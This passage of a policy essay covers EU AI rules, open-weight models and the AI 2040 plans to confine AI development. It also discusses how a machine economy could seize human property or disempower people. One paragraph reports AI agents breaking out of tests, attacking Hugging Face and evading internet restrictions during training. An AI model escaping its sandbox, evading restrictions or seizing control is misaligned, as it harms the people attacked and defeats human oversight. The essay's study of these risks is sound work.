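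Commission staff estimated that applying the high-risk rules without standards would cost companies an extra €68–204 million a year. The estimate rests on a survey in which a fifth of respondents expected their costs to rise by more than 80%, another 40% expected smaller increases, and the rest gave no figure. The staff could get their average of 34% only by counting everyone who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Among those who answered, the average would be about 57%. Neither average is very reliable, because the published percentages could have come from as few as 15 respondents.

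Late standards were a real problem, but they only partly explain why the Commission changed its mind. When the companies asked for a pause in July 2025, the standards were already late, yet a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause the next day. By November, when the Commission proposed one, the deadline was closer, and the companies and several governments had kept up the pressure. Late standards can't explain the looser rule on staff training, because that rule didn't depend on them.

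The influence of the American government is harder to establish. The official documents don't mention it, but officials would be unlikely to write that they had changed a law because of a threat. The EU kept the rules on general-purpose models, even though they affect American developers most and American officials had criticised them. So if the threats affected the Act, they mainly affected rules that European companies also wanted to postpone.

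Most likely, fear of falling behind made the Commission willing to reopen the law, and the missing standards gave it a good reason to change the dates. Economic competition therefore loosened the boundary, though by less than the companies wanted.

### Products that arrived late

Europeans have had to wait for several well-known AI products:

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
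| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months |

All five reached the EU before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, so those duties can't have delayed them directly. Google postponed Bard after Ireland's data protection regulator raised concerns. Meta paused its assistant after the same regulator objected to its plan to train models on Facebook and Instagram posts. Apple blamed its delay on the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. Postponing the AI Act would have done little to prevent these delays.

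The table also leaves out products that arrived on time, such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in Europe and the United States on the same day in 2023. Most of the waits were short compared with the life of a business or a hospital, although ten months is a long time in a field where products go out of date in a year.

Meta has gone further and withheld some models. In July 2024 it said it would not offer its upcoming image-handling models to customers in the EU, because it found the regulation there unpredictable. The licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, gives no rights to people living in the EU or to companies based there. A European company can still use a product that someone else built on these models, but it cannot build one itself.

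### Investment and adoption

Draghi's report put venture capital investment in AI in 2023 at about $8 billion in the EU and $68 billion in the United States. The AI Act was not yet law, although investors knew it was coming. The report also blamed Europe's fragmented markets, expensive energy and shortage of risk capital.

Even the upper estimate of what the delay saves, €204 million a year, is less than half of 1% of that $60 billion gap. Regulation can also cost a company money outside its compliance budget, for instance if an investor chooses an American start-up because its legal position is clearer. Nobody has a good measure of how often this happens, so the rules may have a larger effect than the staff estimated, but it would have to be a hundred times larger to account for most of the gap.

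Adoption figures also give little support to the idea that the Act held companies back. According to the European Commission, 13.5% of EU companies with ten or more employees used AI, as did 41% of large companies. In Eurostat's figures for 2024, the share was about 28% in Denmark and 3% in Romania. Both countries are subject to the Act, so it can't explain why Denmark's rate was nine times Romania's. Comparisons with the United States are less reliable, because the American census survey covers only the previous two weeks and includes the smallest firms.

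### Foreign chips, cloud services and models

Even a European company that follows every European rule usually depends on foreign suppliers for its AI. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run large models, and TSMC makes them, mainly in Taiwan. Draghi reported that three American companies had more than 65% of the European market for cloud computing, which is computing power rented over the internet, while the largest European provider had 2%. Most of the leading models are American or Chinese, though Europe has a serious model developer in Mistral.

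Other governments can restrict Europe's supply of AI chips. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could import. It exempted ten EU members, including France and Germany, but would have capped imports by the other 17, including Poland. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply, and the EU had no vote on either decision.

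*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, is more positive about Europe's position. It divides AI into layers, from minerals and energy up to models and applications, and rates EU members as leaders in every layer except computing hardware. This rating is generous, since a country can rank among the leaders in models and still be far behind the top country.

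The EU has one unusually strong source of leverage in the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Nvidia and TSMC depend on these machines. But ASML relies on American parts, and the US government has already used its influence to restrict what the company sells to China. If the EU threatened to withhold the machines from the United States, it would risk losing the chips it needs.

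### What open-weight models change

Open-weight models reduce this dependence. A European hospital can download one and run it on its own computers, where the developer can't switch it off or see patients' records. The hospital pays for hardware and electricity but avoids the cost of training, which can reach hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in general, though the lag in cyber skills can differ. With a lag that short, a region that trains no leading models can still have most of what they offer. But the same lag becomes a bigger disadvantage as progress speeds up. If the length of the tasks that the best model can complete doubles every year, a model four months behind can complete tasks about 80% as long. If the length doubles every four months, the model that is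 behind can complete tasks half as long, and if it doubles every two months, a quarter as long.

This way of catching up also depends on other people's decisions. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which could stop publishing them or be told to stop by their government. Europeans would keep the models they had already downloaded, but these would fall further behind every month.

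The same four months limit what the EU can keep out. It can fine a company that sells a nudification app and prosecute a European who uses one, but it can't remove a model from the computers of everyone who has downloaded it. Those users can also strip out the safeguards that the new ban requires. Meta's licence barred law-abiding German companies from building on Llama 4, but a fraudster targeting Germans with fake messages could ignore it. The bans protect least against people with skill and determination, but they are still worth having because most people who would misuse an app on their phone won't set up a model themselves.

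### Can a region afford to hold back?

The Tony Blair Institute, founded by the former British prime minister, argues that political leaders cannot opt out of AI. Tanner and colleagues make a related argument about self-sufficiency, writing that AI rests on shared research, supply chains and data "from which no country can separate entirely". They consider it infeasible for almost any country to control every layer of AI. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a country identifies where it depends on others, buys from several suppliers and makes it easy to switch between them.

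Brookings and the Tony Blair Institute both take money from people or companies that sell AI infrastructure. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC give to Brookings, and the Tony Blair Institute's largest donor is Larry Ellison, co-founder of the cloud company Oracle. Tanner and colleagues disclose the donations to Brookings and deny that the money influenced their findings. The claim about supply chains is hard to dispute regardless of the funding, but it concerns production. A country can still regulate how people use chips even if it can't make its own.

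The AI policy writer Anton Leicht has a different worry, that countries without frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) will lose their leverage over those that have it. In Project Glasswing, an early example, Anthropic alone decided which organisations could use Mythos Preview to find flaws in their software. A government whose hospitals were not on the list could ask for access but needed something to offer in return. On this view, the EU could keep all its rules at home and still gradually lose influence over the technology those rules cover.

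Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gives the best reason to think the EU can keep its influence. She coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread to other countries through the market. A company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, and if separate versions of its product cost too much, it sells the European version everywhere. Apple put USB-C charging ports in its iPhones worldwide in 2023, more than a year before an EU law required them in Europe.

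For AI, the effect should be strongest on models, because few developers would pay to train a second model just for Europe. If the EU requires safety tests before a model goes on sale there, users elsewhere benefit from the same tests. In 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on how to meet the rules for general-purpose models, but Meta refused. The effect should be weaker on features, because a company can switch off a feature for European users at almost no cost, as Apple did.

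The Brussels effect also depends on how large Europe's market is compared with the rest of the world's. Suppose a developer earns $25 billion a year worldwide, including $5 billion from the EU, and EU tests would delay each year's new model by a week everywhere. The delay costs at most a week's sales, or about $0.5 billion, so the developer accepts it to keep the EU's $5 billion. Now suppose the EU grows 2% a year and the rest of the world 25%, as in the earlier example, and the developer's sales grow at the same rates. After twenty years the EU brings in $7.4 billion, but a week's sales worldwide are worth about $33 billion. The developer would then release the model later in Europe than elsewhere, or not release it there at all.

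The rest of the world may never grow that fast, and an international agreement to slow AI down would also change this calculation. At today's growth rates, access to the EU's market will be worth the trouble of complying with its rules for decades. But if AI speeds up growth elsewhere, the EU will have to share in much of that growth to keep its influence over foreign developers. So it has a reason to worry about competitiveness even if it cares only about keeping its rules.

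## The AI 2040 plan to confine fast development

Governments could confine fast development instead of protecting a slow zone such as the EU from a faster world. If they could keep the most dangerous development inside monitored sites, people elsewhere would not need stockpiles or their own chip factories to stay out of the race.

*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit that forecasts AI development, is probably the most detailed proposal of this kind. Six authors, led by Thomas Larsen, wrote it as a year-by-year story and offer it as a recommendation, not a prediction. They expect superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, to arrive in about 2030 without such a plan. Plan A delays it until 2040. According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a guide from a Japanese consultancy, they put the chance of anything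 like Plan A happening at 3 to 15%, and the chance of a race at nearly full speed at 25 to 50%.

### Counting the chips

In the story, an American president proposes a deal in 2029, and China accepts partly because it is losing the race. Neither government trusts the other, so they start with specialised chips, which they can count. Software can cross borders in seconds, but training a leading model takes huge numbers of these chips. Only a few factories make them, and they fill buildings whose power supplies are easy to spot.

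Companies first declare any purchase of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. Within a year, inspectors have accounted for every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Chipmakers and their suppliers also declare their sales, so analysts can look for sold chips that no owner has declared. Each country sends inspectors to the other's data centres. Meanwhile, all new training stops, but customers can still use existing models. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute, and most other countries have joined the deal.

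Training resumes in 2030 under a ceiling on how capable models may be, and the ceiling rises at the same pace everywhere. Companies have to publish nearly all their AI research, so any company with enough compute can catch up. In 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field, governments stop raising the ceiling. Researchers, most of them AI systems by then, work on how to make more capable AI trustworthy. In 2040 regulators begin to allow further development, and people hand so much over to AI that they could no longer shut it down.

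The boundary is temporary because the plan is to hold fast development back for about a decade and then let it proceed. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, says the pause could continue if the safety research were unfinished.

### Zones for robots

Monitoring data centres would not be enough, because AI-run factories could also upset the balance of power. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, imagines the American economy growing 150% a year and the Chinese economy 100%. If they started out equal, the American economy would be about nine times the size of the Chinese economy after ten years.

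Under Plan A, governments restrict AI-run industry to special economic zones, which all parties monitor. They also cap growth in robot and compute production at fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. The declaration threshold implies that the world had about 280 million H100-equivalents when the deal began, so the American compute cap is about 18 times that total.

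Production that quadruples every year grows a hundredfold in about 3.3 years and about a millionfold in ten. Growth in the story is somewhat slower, with the world's compute reaching 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034, a little over 200 times the starting figure about five years earlier. Kokotajlo also describes a limit on the whole economy of one doubling a year, which would allow a hundredfold increase in 6.6 years.

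In the story, demand for robots is so high that a permit for one costs around $200,000. At that price, permits for all 80 million robots would be worth $16 trillion, about half of what the American economy now produces in a year. The government uses most of the money from robot and compute permits to pay every American adult a "citizen's dividend", which starts at $45,000 a year in 2032. With roughly 270 million adults, the dividend would cost about $12 trillion a year, so the figures are at least compatible.

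### Life outside the zones

The zones keep the robot factories away from people's homes, but life outside the zones still changes quickly. American output grows about 50% in 2032 and a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039. Seven years of 80% growth would multiply output about 60 times, an increase that would take about 140 years at the usual 3%. About 60% of American adults work now, but in one account of the story, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036 or 2037. Hamamoto, who used the version available in October, gives 17% for 2038.

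Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts there is a realistic path to 50% growth in one year, and AI 2040 treats its own economic model as uncertain. But slower growth would make life outside the zones more predictable only if AI also did less of the work.

The dividend might make it easier to live slowly in this world. A furniture maker who received $45,000 could keep his hand tools even if robots made chairs for almost nothing, because he would not need to sell any. But land would be harder to buy. AI 2040 predicts that automation will make manufactured goods very cheap and things in fixed supply more expensive, so Amish parents looking for farms for their sons would face even higher prices. They could afford the farms only if their dividends rose as fast as the price of land.

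The dividend is also much smaller outside the United States, averaging $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035, when Americans get about $1 million. The authors call this a concession to political reality rather than what they think is fair. A slow community in a poor country would get some protection from an uncontrolled race but little of the money that might help it live beside the zones.

### Better algorithms and ordinary computers

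Counting chips works only as long as dangerous AI needs a lot of them. If a training run needs 100,000 chips, a tenfold improvement in efficiency reduces that to 10,000, and two more reduce it to 100, which would fit in one room. Alexander thinks a deal that does not rely on trust becomes impossible once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, because anyone could hide a few computers.

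AI 2040 proposes making progress depend more on bigger data centres than on better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm. Regulators would ban training methods they thought unsafe, and publicly available AI would be deliberately made bad at AI research. AI 2040 also predicts that companies will put less effort into new algorithms if they have to share them with rivals.

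Companies might still invest in research to be first, or to attract scientists who like to publish. Romeo Dean, one of the six authors, has accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. Hidden projects also get free ideas from published research. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted governments to restrict who may learn about advanced AI, as the United States once did with radar. One of the authors replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

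Another commenter doubted that regulators could act quickly enough. In his hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about making its chatbot more pleasant to use, and academics notice that the chatbot also seems more intelligent. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints. By the time it raises the matter with India, companies elsewhere have copied the method and no government wants to start a diplomatic fight. He thought regulation of this kind could at best halve the speed of algorithmic progress. The EU's trouble with late standards and late enforcement authorities makes this scenario believable.

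Ordinary phones and computers are another possible leak. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Alexander, 2026) cites Plan A's estimate that training one leading model would require linking 5 to 10% of all those in the world. Nobody could do that secretly, but if algorithms became ten times as efficient, 0.5 to 1% would be enough. If production of consumer devices looked likely to reach about twice today's level, governments would limit sales with tradable permits or require chips that can't train AI. Consumers have already paid higher prices because the AI race caused a memory shortage, and Plan A's limits might raise prices too.

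Governments would also stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. People could keep the models they had already downloaded and might improve them with newly published methods, which worries some critics.

The open-weight ban also means that nearly everyone would use AI in data centres that governments monitor. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, objects that governments could then read almost anything people did with AI. Plan A does allow services that keep no record of customers' requests, but it limits consumer services that fully guarantee this to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, compared with 100 billion for services without such a guarantee. One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work without the ban and with much more private use. If so, governments could drop the ban and relax the limit on private services, the two measures that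 most restrict ordinary users' freedom.

### Hidden chips and countries outside the deal

In the story, inspectors can't trace about 1% of the chips sold, mostly because smugglers kept no records. They later find half of these with satellite images, and governments offer money and amnesty to people who hand in the rest. Alexander reports that the project's estimate is slightly higher, at 1.5% of existing chips. The project calculates that a secret programme using those chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

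Growth in legal compute makes hidden chips less important. If 0.5% of the original 280 million H100-equivalents stayed hidden, that would be 1.4 million. By 2034 the legal total is 60 billion, so the hidden chips would equal about 0.002% of it. They would also wear out and be hard to replace. This argument is weaker if a hidden project needs much less compute than a legal one, or if it can steal a large model instead of training its own. AI 2040 also predicts reliable lie detectors by the late 2030s, which would make secret projects much harder to staff, but nobody has built such a device yet.

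Countries outside the deal are less dangerous if they can't get chips. Alexander thinks the United States and China could manage without other countries' consent, because every important chip designer and factory is in one of the two or in a country they strongly influence. Dave Friedman, a critic of the plan, disagrees. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, he points out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would want something in return for cooperating. Their control of essential parts of the supply chain gives them bargaining power that most countries lack.

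The plan gives 35% of compute and robots to the United States, 20% to China and 45% to everyone else, mainly nuclear powers and countries with data centres or chip industries. China might object, since it already leads the United States in making industrial robots.

### Stopping altogether

The project also describes Plan S, a near-total halt. Under it, governments track most existing chips, forbid large training runs and ban research into better algorithms. People can still use existing models, with roughly twice as much compute because none is needed for training. AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning, and progress slows at least tenfold, so a dangerous algorithm that would have taken five years to discover takes fifty or more.

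A taboo might not be enough to achieve this, because much AI research looks like ordinary programming and could be done in private. But Plan S would leave the outside world far more predictable than Plan A, and officials would find it easier to understand. AI 2040 says Plan S might be the better plan.

AI 2040 still prefers Plan A to the halt in Plan S, which it argues would plausibly collapse within a decade or so. Researchers would have learned less about safety by then, since they would have had no new models to study. Hidden chips would also matter more if legal development had stopped. A secret project with 100,000 chips might overtake everyone under Plan S, but would probably fall behind under Plan A.

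One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested destroying the chip factories and the machines needed to rebuild them. He estimated that if the deal then failed, it would take 10 to 20 years to return to the frontier. One of the authors thought this might be at least as good as Plan A, but still worried about secret projects. The commenter was less worried, because he thought spies would probably discover such a project and other countries would bomb it.

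The choice depends heavily on how long a deal can last. If it will last only ten years, it makes sense to use them to learn how to control AI. If it could last a century, waiting looks better, since governments might become friendlier and wiser. Plan S would also avoid building the enormous stock of compute that would make a race more dangerous if Plan A failed.

### Would the two countries keep the deal?

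Friedman argues that a shared fear of AI is not enough to produce a deal that both the United States and China can accept. Plan A gives China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and he expects Washington to reject this. If the deal preserved the American lead, Beijing would see it as an attempt to hold China back. Plan A requires more of the leader than Stafford and Trager's pact, in which the leader shares only older discoveries and keeps its lead.

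*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether China would want the agreement. American models are perhaps eight months ahead, but China leads in batteries, electricity and many kinds of manufacturing, so its leaders may not believe they are about to lose. One of the plan's authors replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is true, but an agreement requires both sides to want it at the same time.

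The review also criticizes Plan A for having no procedure for settling disputes. In the story's 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns while people are using it. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until China gives way. An author replied that this is still better than the present situation, and invited critics to propose something better. But when a deal depends on the outcome of a phone call, the people it is meant to protect have little idea what to expect.

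Kokotajlo expects more cooperation than critics do because he thinks AI, under present conditions, is more likely than not to turn on its owner, whereas a country's nuclear weapons are unlikely to. Each government would therefore have a reason to slow down even if its rival posed no threat. This helps only if leaders share his view of the risk. They might agree in public that AI is dangerous but still expect to control their own.

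According to Friedman, AI 2040 estimates a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the annual risk were constant, it would be about 6.3%, and the deal would have roughly an even chance of lasting until 2040. Past agreements don't suggest much better odds. Alexander notes that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before the last one expired in 2026, but the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

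Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, limited inspections of civilian data centres and shared tests for a few dangerous capabilities. These would be easier to agree on, though they would leave most of the race unconfined.

### Data centres as hostages

If the deal broke down after years of growth, the two countries would have far more compute than before and could race faster. Plan A would therefore make the new data centres easy to destroy. China would build its new ones in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the other side's forces could quickly reach them. If the deal failed, the Americans and Canadians would try to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy them to prevent this. The roles would be reversed in Mongolia. Plan A calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the Cold War idea that neither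 side would start a nuclear war it could not survive.

Friedman thinks exposed data centres would invite a first strike. Nuclear deterrence is stable partly because some weapons, such as missiles on submarines, would survive an attack. Since data centres would not survive one, each government might want to seize or destroy the other's in a crisis before it lost its own. He also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient land, though both countries would have their own views about hosting a target.

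His comparison misses that data centres are hostages rather than weapons. Destroying a rival's missiles may prevent retaliation, but destroying its data centres leaves its missiles intact, so it can still destroy the attacker's data centres in return. Striking first would make sense mainly for a country that depended less on AI than its rival, or one that could capture the chips before their owner destroyed them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the first possibility, suggesting that China might one day gain an advantage by provoking the destruction of everyone's compute.

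A false alarm is a more serious problem. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree for months about whether a hidden AI project had become dangerous. An anxious or unstable leader could act on the wrong opinion. By then, most Americans would live on a dividend from compute and robot permits, so destroying the data centres could also end their income.

### Slowing down without a verified deal

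Governments were still far from such an agreement in September 2026, when all G20 members endorsed American principles on AI. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that the principles are non-binding and urge countries not to create new AI regulators. But some companies have slowed down on their own, and their experience gives some evidence of how long restraint lasts when no company can be sure that its rivals will slow down too.

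In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The exception applies when a rival is close behind or already ahead, which is when a company is under the most pressure to take risks.

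Companies did pause training after incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models that involved tools, and it shelved a model planned for release in October.

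These pauses support Kokotajlo's point that developers have their own reasons to fear what they build. But each company was responding to its own accidents, and its rivals did not wait. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. METR estimated that Anthropic's research was still moving faster in October, after the company's pause, than a year earlier.

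A law could bind all American companies at once. In August the AI Futures Project suggested the United States might start with domestic rules and seek an international deal later. Hamamoto lists the options, including a temporary pause and a rule that companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Another option would reserve perhaps 70% of a company's compute for customers and 25% for published safety work, leaving 5% for everything else. On 30 September Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that the leading companies spend about half their compute on AI research and development, and proposed cutting this to around 10%.

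Such a law would remove the excuse that another American company might race ahead. It would also slow Chinese developers somewhat, because they learn from American models. But they could still eventually overtake American companies, which would probably ask for an exception like the one in Anthropic's policy as soon as the Chinese developers came close.

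## A reserve for humans beside a machine economy

Under Plan A, people would give up control of AI in 2040. Some people hope that humans could then keep all or most of the Earth and go on living at a human pace while machines run a far faster economy. This would be the largest slow zone, and its members would be much weaker than their neighbours.

### Cities for emulated minds

The most detailed picture of such a world is *The Age of Em* (2016) by Hanson, the economist who thinks groups like the Amish may replace the society around them. He imagines that within about a century people learn to scan a human brain and run a copy of it on a computer. This emulated mind, or "em", thinks like the original person and can do the same job. Employers can copy a good worker a million times, so wages fall to roughly what it costs to run an em. Humans can't live on that, so they all have to retire.

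Hanson expected ordinary AI to be less than halfway to human ability when the first ems arrived. That now looks unlikely, but much of his reasoning applies to any machine workers that are cheap to copy.

The typical em runs a thousand times faster than a human, so it notices delays that we would not. Two ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if their hardware is within about 15 kilometres of each other, which gives them a strong reason to crowd into a few cities. Computers packed that closely produce a lot of heat. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects the cities to be near the poles and the sea, where cooling is easier, and suggests that the first might be in Norway. The cities would be too hot for people. Because the ems have little use for the rest of the planet, humans keep it without anyone having to enforce a boundary.

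That could change quickly, since Hanson estimates that the em economy would double every few weeks. He starts from the time today's factories need to make machines equal to their own, which is one to three months in the passage quoted by Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). He also cites history, in which farming societies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial societies faster still. But a factory can copy itself in a month only if mines, power stations and planning offices work fast enough to support it. Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, replied on Econlib (2016) that the world economy will never double even once a year, because there are too many political, technological and social bottlenecks.

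An em city that covered 100 square kilometres and doubled in area every month would cover all the land on Earth in less than two years. A real city would spread more slowly because it would also grow upwards and become denser. Still, Hanson had reason to be careful when he told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that ems would leave the rest of the Earth to humans "at least for a while". He expects the em era to last only a year or two of human time and does not claim to know what would follow.

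During that time humans would live on their investments. Their share of the world's wealth would fall, but their total wealth would rise fast. If the economy doubled 12 times in a year and human investments doubled 10 times, humans as a group would have a quarter of their original share and be about a thousand times as rich. But someone who owned no shares or land when wages collapsed would have nothing to invest, so Hanson advises making sure beforehand that everyone has assets or insurance.

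The ems' speed also makes promises harder to rely on. In another Econlib post, Caplan calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance per human year would be about 40%, which assumes about 100 generations a year. If ems run a thousand times as fast as humans and a generation lasts 25 of their years, there would be 40 generations a year and the chance would be 18%, which is still high. For the reserve to have a 90% chance of lasting a human century, or 100,000 em years, the risk of seizure would have to be about one in a million per em year.

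Hanson replied that Caplan had taken him to be offering more reassurance than he could give. After the two debated later that year, Hanson explained in an Econlib comment that he had meant to put the chance that ems would exterminate humans within a year at no more than 30%.

### Why machines might respect human property

Hanson hopes that law will protect humans. In "Prefer Law to Values", a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, he compared living among very capable robots to having to retire in a foreign country. A retiree there has no skills to sell and doesn't need the locals to share her opinions, but she does need them to respect her property. Hanson thought they probably would if they used the same law to keep the peace among themselves. His book applies this to ems, suggesting in a passage quoted in the Overcoming Bias post "Caplan on Age of Em" that ems may be reluctant to rob humans if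 both rely on closely connected legal and financial systems and have many social ties.

Guive Assadi gives a fuller version in *The case for AI property rights*. He works for Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers and so gains from faster automation. He wants AIs with lasting goals to be able to earn wages, own property and make contracts, so that they would have something to lose in a revolt.

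Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't divide up Alaska, where private and state property is worth about $1 trillion. They could amend the Constitution to allow it, and they would easily win a war. Each of their residents would gain about $3,000. He thinks they refrain mainly because everyone would wonder who was next, and people who fear confiscation stop working and investing.

In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview from February 2026, Assadi applies this to a world of machines with different abilities. Suppose the most capable machines consider seizing human property because humans no longer do useful work. The least capable machines still have jobs, but they know that newer models will replace them and that they will then have only their savings. They have good reason to oppose a rule that allows the seizure of property from anyone who no longer does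 useful work. Even the most capable machines might hold back, because the others could strike or demand higher wages.

His interviewer, Daniel Filan, wondered whether machines would see themselves as next, since people could design them to be easy to upgrade. Assadi replied that humans might upgrade themselves too. Upgrading might save their property, but people who rebuilt their minds to keep up with machines would have left the slow zone.

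Assadi's main historical evidence is Russia after the 1917 revolution, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories. He told Filan that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. A civil war caused some of the decline. The Bolsheviks also took property from people who were producing food and goods, so the collapse is weak evidence about what would happen if machines took property from people who produced nothing.

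Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to make a related case. They argue that under current law humans and AIs would each do best to disable the other first, and that rights to own property and make contracts would reduce this danger. Assadi says they assume that machines will still want to buy human labour. His own argument does not need this assumption, so it is more useful for a reserve whose members have nothing to sell.

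The argument's strength depends on how much the machines would gain by seizing human property and how much they would frighten each other by doing so. If humans owned 1% of everything, seizing it would make the machines about 1% richer, once. A panic that cost them 2% of their wealth would outweigh that gain. As the human share shrank, the machines would have less to gain. But the panic might shrink too, because a machine has little reason to expect the same treatment as creatures so unlike itself.

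Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10% if governments follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He accepts that the argument fails if one AI, or a closely coordinated group, outgrows everyone else so fast that it no longer needs to trade.

### Taxes and forced sales

A machine majority could force humans out of the reserve without abolishing property, simply by taxing land. Hanson noted in 2009 that newcomers to a democracy might vote to overturn the law under which the existing citizens prosper. Suppose a family has an income of $50,000 and lives on land worth $500,000, which the government taxes at 1% of its value each year, or $5,000. If machines want the land for data centres, its value might rise 30% a year while the family's income rises 5%. After eleven years, the tax would be about $90,000 and the family's income about $86,000. The family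 would have to sell the land, for about $9 million, and leave.

Machines that owned land would pay the same tax, so by Assadi's reasoning many of them would oppose it. This gives humans some protection against a general tax on wealth, but less against a tax on something only they need in large amounts, such as farmland.

One of Assadi's examples shows how much a weaker people can lose without losing everything. President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native American nations such as the Cherokee to take up modern farming, so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land. He then wanted to press them to sell the rest. White settlers invaded Cherokee land anyway, and Andrew Jackson, president from 1829, sided with the settlers and broke the treaties. Assadi thinks breaking them was against the interests of the United States, because other nations then had no reason to trust American promises.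 He considers Jefferson's plan economically rational, but doesn't claim it was just. If machines treated humans as Jefferson wanted to treat the Cherokee, humans would keep secure property rights over a small part of the Earth.

### Agreements that humans cannot join

People rely on property law partly because they can't fully trust each other. Machines might find better ways to make agreements. Two companies run by machines could simulate each other thousands of times to see whether either would cheat. They could also jointly design an AI to enforce a deal, which Assadi calls a treaty bot. If machines no longer needed property law among themselves, they would have less reason to keep it for humans. Filan suggested that such methods might be as far beyond human contracts as language is beyond animal signals, and pointed out that people eat pigs even though pigs presumably don't want to die.

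Assadi replied that pigs have never taken part in a system of mutual restraint, whereas humans and machines would start out in the same one. A man who sells ice cream on the beach understands little of how Amazon works, yet Amazon doesn't rob him. In his essay, Assadi adds that machines would still have trouble trusting each other, since one side could hide a flaw in a treaty bot. Machines that couldn't use the new methods would share humans' fears.

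The example of the ice cream seller is less comforting than it seems, because a government stronger than Amazon also protects him. Assadi's worst historical case is Tasmania, where British settlers in the early 19th century killed or removed almost all the Aboriginal people, though some descendants survive. The two sides shared no law, and the gap in technology was huge. Assadi concludes that expropriation is most likely when a powerful, clearly separate society of machines suddenly meets human society.

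This is a problem for a reserve, because both he and Hanson expect close ties with the machines to protect humans. The more humans keep to themselves, the fewer contracts, friendships and institutions they share with the machines. The Amish, who sell furniture to their neighbours, would be a better model in this respect than an isolated Earth, but humans would need something to sell to the machines.

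### When governments and companies stop needing people

Humans could also lose control without any machine planning to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that markets and governments serve people partly because they need them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending equals about 70% of the economy. Companies sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. A government that depends on taxes from workers has to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If it gets most of its money from taxes on AI companies, it can neglect people with little harm to itself.

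Competition would drive the change. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one whose machines decided faster. The winners could spend their profits on lobbying and advertising to shift laws and public opinion in favor of replacing more people. Voters who objected would have less money and influence each year. Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI do what its owner wants would not prevent this, because the owners would still be competing.

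In his Slate Star Codex review of Hanson's book, Scott Alexander imagines where this might end. A battery company replaces its workers, its inventor and its chief executive with machines. Later, its investors are automated banks and its customers are automated companies that move raw materials. Every change makes the company more profitable, but by the end it does nothing for any human.

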